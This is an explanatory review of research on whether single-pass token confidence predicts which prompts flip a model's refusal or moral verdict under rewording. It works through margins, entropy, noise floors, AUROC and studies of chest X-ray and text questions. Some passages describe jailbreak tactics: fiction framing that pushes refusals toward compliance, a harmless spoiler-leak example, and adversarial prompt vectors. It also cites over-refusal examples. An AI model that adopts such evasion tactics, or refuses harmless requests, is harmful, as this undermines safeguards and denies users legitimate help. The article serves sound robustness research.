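# Single-pass confidence as a predictor of rephrasing-sensitive safety behavior

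## What are single-pass confidence and rewording-sensitive behavior?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A single run on one prompt therefore provides a measure of the model's certainty about what it is about to write. Any such measure is called single-pass confidence.

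Rewording-sensitive behavior occurs when a model makes a different decision after the same request is put in other words. For example, a model may refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another, or blame someone in one telling of a quarrel and clear them in the next. Finding such prompts directly takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write the rewordings, run them all and compare the results. If low single-pass confidence predicted which prompts are sensitive to rewording, a single run could replace much of that work.

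### From logits to confidence scores

The network's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

Take a prompt whose answer comes down to "Yes" or "No", with logits of 5.00 and 2.06. Softmax over these two gives 0.95 and 0.05. A second prompt gives 0.60 and 0.40. Four scores describe how sure the model is in each case:

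| Score | How to compute it | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | the largest probability | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Decision margin | logit of one decision minus logit of the other | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Token entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p*, in nats | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For two options it peaks at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when both are equally likely, so the model is almost evenly split on the second prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, use this two-way setup for questions about chest X-rays. They read the "Yes" and "No" logits from one pass and drop all other tokens. They point out that entropy then depends only on the size of the margin, so entropy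 and margin size rank any set of prompts by confidence in the same order.

With more than two options, top probability, margin and entropy are no longer equivalent measures of confidence. For example, the top probability is 0.60 both when two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and when five options have one at 0.60 and four at 0.10. From the first case to the second, the log-probability margin over the runner-up rises from 0.41 to 1.79, which suggests a more confident model, but entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.23 nats, which suggests a less confident one. A study of five-way moral verdicts therefore has to report which score it used.

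Most answers have more than one token, and the likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so length normalisation uses the geometric mean instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) treats that correction as a heuristic and argues for the plain likelihood of the most likely answer, approximated by taking the top token at every step. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a decision. Suppose a refusal opens with three tokens of probability 0.60, 0.99 and 0.98. The model chooses to refuse at the first token, and the other two finish the phrase. The product is 0.58, but the geometric mean is 0.83, which makes an uncertain choice look fairly confident. Mean token entropy, another common score defined in *LM-Polygraph* (2023),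 dilutes the decision in the same way.

It can also be hard to find the token that determines whether the model refuses. "I'm" may open "I'm sorry" or "I'm happy to help", so the model can be confident in its first token while the decision is still open. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so token entropy can be high even when the meaning is not in doubt. Similarly, a model may split its probability between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" when it will refuse either way.

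Single-pass confidence depends on both the prompt and the position at which the score is read. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, the mean token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so rescaling the scores would not have removed the difference.

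### Stated confidence and agreement across runs

Two other quantities also go by the name of confidence, and neither is single-pass token confidence.

When a user asks a model for its confidence as a percentage, the model generates the number as text, and that number is only loosely related to its token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two on eight classification tasks and 30 models and found an average item-level correlation of only 0.135. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token log-probabilities explained 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token confidence on the same items. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating softmax probabilities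 as ground truth, and note that the probabilities often bunch near 1 in instruction-tuned models, which have further training to follow requests. Nearly every deployed assistant is instruction-tuned, so a screen may have to rely on differences as small as that between 0.98 and 0.999.

The other quantity is agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt. It can be measured as the share of runs that give the most common answer, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls self-consistency, or as the entropy of the decisions, here called sampling entropy. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran dilemmas 15 times each, with five possible verdicts. If 12 of the 15 runs gave one verdict and 3 gave another, sampling entropy would be 0.50 nats, or 0.31 after dividing by its maximum, ln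 5.

When a decision takes a single token, the share of "Yes" answers over many runs at temperature 1 approaches the token probability of "Yes". Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so the two values no longer match at other settings. At 0.4, the temperature van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, a 0.60 to 0.40 split becomes roughly 0.73 to 0.27. The gap can widen further if the model writes an explanation before its verdict, because a token score at the verdict then reflects only that explanation, while repeated runs cover many. Evidence about sampling entropy therefore suggests how single-pass confidence might behave, but it cannot replace direct evidence.

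### Flips and the noise floor

A flip is a change of decision between two wordings or two runs, such as from yes to no, from refusing to complying, or from blame to no blame. The flip rate is the share of prompts that flip or, in studies that count comparisons, the share of comparisons that do. This choice of denominator changes the rate a good deal. Sadanandan and Behzadan count an item as flipping if any of its roughly five paraphrases changes the answer. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, about 23% of items would flip.

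Some decisions change without any rewording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each temperature, and had another model label each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its top token, the decision still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of this variation comes from the labelling model, which can label the same response differently on different runs. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patient details from medical notes, describes the mundane causes of the rest. Parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and cloud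 services route requests to different machines. If an early token changes, everything after it changes too.

The noise floor is how often verdicts flip when the same text is rerun, and a rewording effect means little unless it exceeds that rate. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, the floor ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same text would. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

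In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) correct for inconsistency on identical prompts when they measure the effect of rewording. They test models that grade other models' outputs, giving each grader every item four times, twice in one wording and twice in another. They measure the effect of rewording as agreement between wordings minus agreement between repeats. But if a grader often contradicts itself on identical prompts, rewording can't lower its agreement much further, so a noisy model can look insensitive to wording. For this reason, they do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90.

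### Paraphrases, reframings and changed questions

A paraphrase keeps the meaning and the request the same. For example, *JudgeSense* pairs "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?", each with an instruction to reply YES or NO. Any difference in the answers is therefore due to the model's inconsistency.

A reframing keeps the core request or conflict but changes the narrator, context or setting, for example by turning a first-person complaint into a story about "the main person". A flip here is less clearly a fault, because a narrator's voice carries some information about the narrator, and a thoughtful human reader might also respond to it.

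Other edits change what the prompt asks, so the answer should change too. For a healthy patient, the right answer is no to "Is X present?" but yes to "Can you rule out X?" Such edits are easy to mistake for rewordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan tag them in advance and repeat their analysis without them. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that an earlier version of their benchmark, since withdrawn, contained a template with inverted polarity, which inflated measured disagreement for every grader.

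### Refusals, value judgments and jailbreaks

Three behaviors matter for safety here, and each has its own kind of flip.

The first behavior is refusal. For example, a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer because of the word "kill", but answers when asked how to stop the process. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. It is more dangerous when a model refuses a harmful request in one wording but complies with it in another.

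Value judgments have no answer key. One dilemma in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's set concerns a man who questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of four models found no one at fault. When the post ended with the narrator's assertion that he had done nothing wrong, instead of with a question, three of the four moved to blaming him. (That edit adds a cue about the narrator, so it is at best a reframing.)

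A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise withhold. As a harmless example, a bookshop's AI assistant that has been told never to reveal endings might refuse to say how a novel ends, but give the ending away when a customer asks for a scene in which two librarians discuss the last chapter. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary rewordings because someone deliberately searches for wording that works, and only a change from refusal to unsafe answer counts. A model that refuses a request under five casual paraphrases may still answer it after hundreds of deliberate attempts.

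### Judging a confidence score

Suppose ten prompts, each with the probability of the model's chosen decision from one run, and a later check of whether a paraphrase changed the decision:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Flips? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

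AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score rates the model as less sure on a random flipping prompt than on a random stable one. Three flipping and seven stable prompts make 21 pairs. The model is less sure on prompt E than on four of the stable prompts, on H than on six, and on J than on all seven, so the score ranks 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can mislead on its own. Sadanandan and Behzadan caution that a model that says yes to almost everything rarely flips, and that entropy may rank its few flips very well even though the model is useless.

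Acting on a ranking requires a cut-off. Passing only prompts with confidence of 0.80 or above keeps seven of the ten, a coverage of 70%. One of those seven flips (14%), compared with 30% when there is no screening. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 excludes that prompt but lowers coverage to 40%.

A confidence score is calibrated for correctness if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, usually computed over bins of similar confidence. A predicted flip risk can be calibrated in the same way. Assigning all ten prompts a flip risk of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but would have an AUROC of 0.5, because it wouldn't separate the prompts that flip from those that don't. Conversely, halving every margin in the table would change all the probabilities but not the ranking, so the AUROC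 would stay the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a confidence score may be well calibrated overall and still fluctuate when the prompt changes slightly. Ranking is the more practical test for refusals and moral verdicts, because a flip can be checked without deciding which answer was right.

### The question

A prompt's flip risk is the probability that a rewording drawn from a set of admissible rewordings leads the model to a different decision than the original wording did. The question is whether a confidence score from a single run on the original wording can rank prompts by flip risk, beyond what the noise floor would produce.

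The definitions don't guarantee that single-pass confidence predicts rewording-sensitive behavior. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) measures sensitivity as the entropy of a model's predictions across rephrasings, and calls uncertainty on a single fixed prompt "orthogonal" to it because the wording never varies. Whether the two are correlated has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the set of rewordings. A score that predicts flips in behavior under light paraphrase may not predict them under a change of narrator or a determined attack.

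## Why would low confidence go with answers that change under rewording?

When a model's scores for two answers are close, a small shift can change which one it gives. If rewording a prompt moves the scores, prompts with close scores should therefore flip more often. Early evidence fitted this idea. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with 12 prompt variants for each question and found that higher confidence in the correct answer went with less sensitivity to wording. But a flip also depends on how much the rewording moves the scores, which confidence on one wording doesn't measure, so the paper goes too far in concluding that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence.

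### A margin and a random shift

For a two-way decision, such as refusing or complying, let *m* be the decision margin on the original wording, with positive values favoring the decision the model makes. A rewording changes both logits and therefore the margin. If *m* is 2, a rewording that lowers the margin by 1.5 doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it by 2.5 does.

This condition is exact. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of how numerical precision affects output, shows that for a whole vocabulary, the top token changes only if another token gains on it by more than the original gap between them. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove a related result for image classifiers: a decision can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes.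 Their proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also covers a language model choosing between two tokens. A small margin relative to the disturbance is necessary for a flip but not sufficient, because the disturbance may favor the original decision.

Getting a probability out of this takes an assumption about the shifts. Suppose that the change in margin follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, here called the spread. The chance that one rewording flips the decision is then the normal tail beyond *m*/*s*:

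P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is an illustrative model, not a measured law. Even for rounding errors, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* warns that the shifts are neither Gaussian nor independent, and there is little reason to expect tidier shifts from rewording.

With a spread of 1.5 logits, the two example prompts from the previous section come out as follows:

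| Probability of the chosen decision | *m* | *m*/*s* | One rewording flips it | At least one of five flips it | One rerun at temperature 1 differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 39% | 92% | 40% |

The figures for five rewordings assume independent shifts. Real paraphrases of one question share most of their content, so their shifts are probably correlated, which would lower the figures.

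The model also predicts that confidence should work better when the spread is small, because only prompts with tiny margins flip and a ranking by margin finds nearly all of them. As the spread grows, prompts with moderate margins flip too and the ranking gets worse. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found this pattern with shortcuts for running models faster, not with rewordings. Small token margins predicted which answers flipped with an AUROC of 0.89 when a shortcut was mathematically exact and changed only the rounding, but 0.78 when it reduced numbers to 8 bits, a bigger disturbance. By the same reasoning, confidence should predict flips better under light paraphrase than under heavy reframing.

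Two models with the same spread *s* can have quite different flip rates, because the rate also depends on how many prompts have margins near zero. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the rate for small Gaussian noise added to the logits. In the notation used here, it is about 0.4 times *s* times the share of prompts per logit of margin near zero. If 10% of prompts had margins distributed evenly between 0 and 1 logit, an *s* of 0.25 would flip about 1% of all prompts.

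### Rewording compared with rerunning

Rerunning the same prompt at temperature 1 can also change the decision, with a probability that depends only on *m*. This probability is 1/(1 + *e*^*m*), which gives the 5% and 40% in the table. Sampling is equivalent to adding a random shift to the margin and taking whichever decision comes out ahead. For every prompt, the shift follows the same logistic distribution with scale 1, a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, whereas the spread from rewording can vary between prompts. With a margin of 2.94, the decision changes in 5% of reruns regardless of the spread, but rewording would almost never change it if the spread were 0.1 and would change it 31% of the time if the spread were 6.

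Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, treat rewording as noise added to the model's internal representation of a question. They prove that if the noise across the boundary between the two leading answers follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, the share of rewordings that produce a given answer equals that answer's softmax probability. Single-pass confidence would then directly give the risk that rewording changes the answer. The noise looked roughly logistic for the model Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, but they note that its scale is generally unknown.

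The proof uses the probability at the average representation over all rewordings, but single-pass confidence comes from one wording. That wording may have an unusually high margin by chance, in which case other wordings will tend to have lower margins. High confidence on a single wording therefore probably overstates stability a little.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that rerunning a question and rewording it provide different information, although they tested how well agreement between answers detects errors and did not try to predict flips. For Mistral-7B, agreement across sampled answers to one fixed wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60. Replacing words with synonyms between runs raised this to 0.86, but for Llama-2-13B it lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.69. Accuracy fell for both models. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed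 the meaning of the question, so part of the added variation may not come from true paraphrases.

### Prompts with unequal shifts

Ranking prompts by margin would also rank them by flip risk if they all had the same spread, but it may not when spreads differ. For example, a prompt with confidence 0.60 and a spread of 0.2 flips about 2% of the time, while a prompt with confidence 0.95 and a spread of 3 flips about 16% of the time. A confidence screen would wrongly rank the first prompt as more likely to flip.

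*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a reason to expect unequal spreads. A model turns each wording into a hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. For small changes, the shift in a token's log-probability is roughly the change in hidden state multiplied by the gradient, which measures how steeply the log-probability responds. Both the change in hidden state and the gradient can differ from prompt to prompt.

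In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of wordings with the same meaning grew from near zero to about 70 over the layers, rather than shrinking as the network processed them. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording, which supports a causal role. But the largest model in this study had 4 billion parameters. The product of gradient and distance is also only an upper bound on the shift, so a large product allows a large shift but doesn't show that one occurs.

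Rewording a question can shift a model's answer margin by a large amount. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) with a yes-minus-no margin of 8.75, a probability above 0.999. For "Is pleural fluid present?" the margin was −0.625, a weak no. If these shifts had a spread of 1.5, the chance of such a flip would be about 3 in a billion. The example therefore rules out a single modest spread for all prompts, but it can't show how common such cases are because it comes from a collection of known flips.

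A screen may work without measuring each prompt's spread. Kalita and Singh measure how far six mild edits, such as blurring, move the logits on a sample of images, and use the upper end of those shifts to set a safe margin. In all 84 runs, the rate at which images above that margin flipped stayed within the chosen limit. The sample needs no correct labels, so the method could in principle work for refusals. However, the guarantee holds only on average over all items, and it lapses if new prompts or rewordings differ from those in the sample.

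### The Token Constraint Bound

Part of what the margin misses can be computed from the same single run, given access to the model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound, an estimate of how large a disturbance to the final hidden state a next-token prediction tolerates. Each token *i* has an output embedding *w*ᵢ, a vector whose dot product with the hidden state gives the token's logit. If *o*ᵢ is the token's probability and *μ* is the probability-weighted average of all the embeddings, the bound is

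δ = ε / √(Σ *o*ᵢ² ‖*w*ᵢ − *μ*‖²)

where ε is the largest change in the probabilities that counts as acceptable. The denominator measures how strongly the probabilities respond to small changes in the hidden state.

The bound depends on both the margin and how far apart the competing tokens' embeddings are. A disturbance raises or lowers the logits of tokens with similar embeddings together, so the gap between them hardly changes, but the same disturbance can close the gap between tokens whose embeddings are far apart.

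For a yes-or-no answer with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula reduces to ε / (√2 *p*(1 − *p*) *d*), where *d* is the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. Because *d* is the same whenever the two tokens are the same, the bound ranks yes-or-no prompts exactly as the margin does. The prompt at 0.95 tolerates about five times as large a disturbance as the prompt at 0.60. Six of the paper's prompts ask whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and for these the bound does increase with the top probability, from 0.68 at 0.65 to 4.47 at 0.98. The bound can improve on the margin's ranking only where the competing tokens vary, as they do when refusals open in different ways.

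The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The bound's correlation with the margin between the top two tokens was 0.62 on 360 high-confidence prompts and −0.40 on 309 more varied prompts. The second correlation is negative because of prompts where many tokens share the probability. Each token's probability is then small and changes little in absolute terms, so the bound is high even if the top token barely leads. The bound measures how much the probabilities move, not whether the top choice changes, so it could be a misleading predictor of flips across varied prompts.

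There is some evidence that the bound helps when choosing between prompts. Liu and colleagues compared prompts tuned for a high bound with prompts tuned for a high probability of the right answer. Average accuracy was similar (0.72 and 0.70), but worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 0.65 for prompts tuned for the bound and 0.40 for the others. This doesn't show whether the bound predicts answer flips on individual prompts.

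The bound also doesn't measure how far a rewording moves the hidden state. In one arithmetic problem about a man paid for trimming branches, adding a short, irrelevant remark about working seven days a week changed the model's answer from correct to wrong. The bound rose from 8.2 to 47.0, so by this measure the wrong answer was more stable than the correct one.

### Shifts in a shared direction

So far the shifts have averaged zero, but a reframing may push every prompt the same way. Suppose that presenting requests as fiction moves all margins 3 logits toward complying on average, with the same random spread of 1.5. A refusal at 0.95 confidence now flips 51% of the time, and a refusal at 0.60 flips 96% of the time. A prompt that the model already complied with at 0.60 flips only about 1% of the time. Confidence still ranks the refusals correctly, but a ranking by confidence alone would wrongly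 place the 0.60 compliance as more likely to flip than the 0.95 refusal. When the shift is shared, a screen has to consider whether the model originally refused or complied.

Shared pushes do occur. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They measured the margin as the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. The margin with the passage was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

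new margin ≈ *a* × old margin + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects are in a picture, the line had a slope *a* of 0.55 and an intercept *b* of −1.05, and it explained 90% of the variance. On that line, a yes becomes a no if its original margin was below 1.91 (a probability below about 0.87). For Qwen2-VL-2B, the cut-off is a probability of about 0.94. An original no stays a no on these lines, even if its margin was small.

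Low confidence still went with flipping, as flip rates were highest among answers with small margins. But Wang and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which the extra text takes a share of the model's attention, shrinking the original margin and adding its own bias. They describe the effect as a distortion that can be estimated, not random noise. The flip rate also depended heavily on how the passage was presented. On one benchmark, the passage flipped 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers when it was added after the question alone, and 42.0% when a line introduced it as a possibly related caption. With that line, the share of yes answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, so nearly all of the flips went from yes to no.

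Liu and Chu also report that prompt templates generally influence the logits more than the questions do, as one would expect if each template shifts the logits in its own way.

Part of a push can be shared across prompts, and part can be specific to each one. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that were placed before the prompt to change models' correct answers to logic problems. The vectors mainly made the models favor one answer across problems. In two Qwen models, the original margin and the type of answer often predicted which judgments would flip but not how far their margins would move. Under new wordings and rephrased prompts, trained vectors flipped 54% to 56% of Gemma 4 31B's correct "valid" judgments, while random vectors of the same size flipped less than 1%. A spread estimated from casual rewordings may therefore be a poor predictor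 of the effect of a disturbance designed to flip answers.

Flip counts can also understate how strongly information affects a model's choices. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation decisions, information about caregiving shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's choice probabilities more than any other combination of model and attribute tested. Only 19% of those decisions flipped, because some started with probabilities too far from 0.5 to cross it.

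### Answers longer than one token

In free text, harmless variation in phrasing can greatly raise token entropy. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.95, split evenly between five ways of opening the refusal, and otherwise begins with "Sure". The margin between refusing and complying is still 2.94, but token entropy is 1.73 nats, compared with 0.20 if there were only one way to refuse. That is higher even than the 0.67 nats of the prompt split 0.60 to 0.40, although the refusal here is much firmer. The gap between the most likely refusal token and "Sure" is only 1.34 logits, which also understates how firm the refusal is. Adding up the probabilities of all refusal openings before computing the margin would fix this example, but requires knowing which openings lead to refusals. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that free text would need semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning.

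The decision may also come after the first token, especially if the model reasons in writing before it answers. For math problems, Liu and colleagues compute their bound just before the final answer, but a rewording could still change the reasoning even if the margin at that point is high.

Longer answers also contain more places where a small shift can change the decision. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of switching to a path that ends in a different decision, the decision would change about 18% of the time, even with high confidence at almost every step. *Exact on Paper* shows how hard it is to separate this effect from confidence. Its margin score, the 10th percentile of the gaps between the top two tokens along the whole output, predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.89, and output length alone did about as well, at 0.88.

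## How well does confidence predict rewording flips on questions with fixed answers?

Yes-or-no questions avoid the complications of longer answers because a single token determines the answer. In the most direct test of whether single-pass confidence predicts flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan used yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and found that token entropy from one pass predicted flips with an AUROC of about 0.82. Text-only studies mostly agree that uncertain answers are less stable, but they measure the link less directly.

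### The chest X-ray test

The questions ask whether an image shows a finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 861 of them from PadChest, a public X-ray collection, each with about five paraphrases written by a language model. Another 196 questions came from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the training questions. PadChest is the harder test because its images come from an unfamiliar source.

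The main model was MedGemma-4B-IT, a medical vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it flipped on 74% of PadChest questions even though it answered 78.7% correctly. Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, in 5 of the model's 34 layers. They used 2,000 MIMIC questions and an objective that rewards both correct and consistent answers. Accuracy on PadChest rose to 91.4% and the flip rate fell to 13.2%, or 114 questions. The main results are for this fine-tuned model.

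Questions whose answers flipped had about 0.17 nats more entropy on the original wording than stable questions, out of a maximum of 0.69. Entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823 on PadChest (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864) and 0.821 on MIMIC. Retraining the adapter with five random seeds gave 0.828 ± 0.021, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run. The answers are read from the logits without sampling, so rerunning the same question should almost never change them, and nearly all of the flips should come from the wording.

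Some rewrites are labeled as changing the clinical question itself. Excluding them reduced the number of flipping questions from 114 to 107 and gave an AUROC of 0.827. Excluding negated rewrites as well left 104 flipping questions and gave an AUROC of 0.826. Altered questions therefore explain very little of the result. However, the labels came from simple rules, and clinicians had individually reviewed a rewrite for only 28 of the 861 questions.

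The confidence score was useful but imperfect for screening answers. Withholding the least certain 20% lowered the error rate from 8.6% of all answers to 3.3% of those that remained, and the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The 12.1% matches the strictest definition of a flip.) The screen withheld roughly 65 of the 104 questions that flipped and missed the other 39. About 38% of the withheld questions flipped. Getting both the error rate and the flip rate below 2.5% required withholding most of the answers.

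### One pass compared with several

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared one pass with two methods that need several. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so that repeated passes differ and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. The second was an ensemble that averages the probabilities from the five adapters. They also tried temperature scaling, which needs only one pass and divides the logits by a number fitted on separate data. On PadChest, the results were as follows:

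| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Coverage at a 5% error rate | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 91.4% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 0.862 |
| One pass, temperature-scaled | 91.0% | 3.6% | 86.7% | same ranking as one pass |
| Ten dropout passes | 91.6% | 10.9% | 88.4% | 0.856 |
| Five-adapter ensemble | 72.6% | 7.8% | 23.8% | 0.751 |

(The temperature-scaled row leaves out the 15% of questions used to fit the temperature.)

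Neither multi-pass method was likely to beat a single pass on PadChest. Dropout affected only the adapter, at a rate of 5%, so the ten passes were almost identical. The five adapters ranged in accuracy from 52% to 92%, so averaging them let the weak ones worsen the result. On MIMIC, where the adapters performed more similarly, the ensemble was more accurate than a single pass (85.7% against 80.6%) and ranked errors better. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore limit their conclusion to these basic versions of the methods and this change of hospital. The comparison also tested only error detection, so it doesn't show that one pass predicts flips as well as several passes would.

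### A second model, and what the result leaves open

Entropy also predicted flips in a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, after the same kind of fine-tuning. The AUROC was 0.83 on 732 PadChest questions and 0.905 on 167 MIMIC questions.

Without fine-tuning, LLaVA-RAD had an even higher AUROC on PadChest, 0.95, but this is misleading. The untuned model answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions, and entropy can rank the rare flips of such a one-sided model very well, as noted earlier. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat only the fine-tuned version as a replication. (A model that ignores the image could be stable for an equally bad reason.)

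Both of the meaningful results come from models trained to answer consistently, and most deployed models have had no such training. The original MedGemma flipped on 74% of questions, which suggests that rewording shifted its margins by a large amount relative to their size. Under the simple model in the previous section, confidence ranks prompts less well in that situation, so the AUROC of 0.82 may be too high for an ordinary model.

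Sadanandan and Behzadan say that some link between small margins and flips is to be expected, and that their contribution is to measure its strength. They do not claim that flip risk rises steadily with entropy. They leave free-text answers, other kinds of scan, and human-written paraphrases to future work.

### Flips on text-only questions

Rewording also changes many answers to text-only questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems, using deterministic decoding. They kept a paraphrase only if its word overlap with the original was below 80% and it passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the pairs, with agreement between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

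Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but many individual responses changed, some for the better and some for the worse. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Faghih and colleagues labelled each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1's label varied between wordings for 29.7% of the questions, although its accuracy was almost the same on the original wording (38.3%) as by majority vote over all wordings (38.4%). On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its answers varied between right and wrong for 15% of questions. A small Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, yet its label varied for 47% of the questions, so most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

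Rates are similar on multiple-choice questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, their answers varied across these wordings for 15% to 30% of questions.

Newer and larger models may flip less. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models answered more consistently as their size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and when they reasoned at length before answering. But size is a poor guide among small models from different families. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four versions of a prompt. On a movie review sentiment test, the gap was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice as large.

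Some apparent flips are scoring errors. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* added an instruction to think step by step, measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%. The scoring program read only the first character of each response, and responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same responses for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. A study that doesn't check for this problem could count scoring errors as flips.

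### Confidence and flips on text-only questions

Zhuo and colleagues compared flips with confidence in 2024. They gave three models, now old, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA in 12 prompt templates. Their sensitivity score is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. With 12 templates, this score can take only seven values, so the four bands in which Zhuo and colleagues report their results correspond to the number of templates that disagreed with the majority:

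| Average confidence | No template disagrees | 1 disagrees | 2–3 disagree | 4–6 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Average confidence was highest for stable questions in all three models. Nearly all of the drop occurred between questions with no disagreement and those where one template produced a different answer. With more disagreement, confidence hardly fell further, and for InternLM2-7B it rose slightly. Average confidence therefore separated stable questions from unstable ones but indicated little about how unstable a question was.

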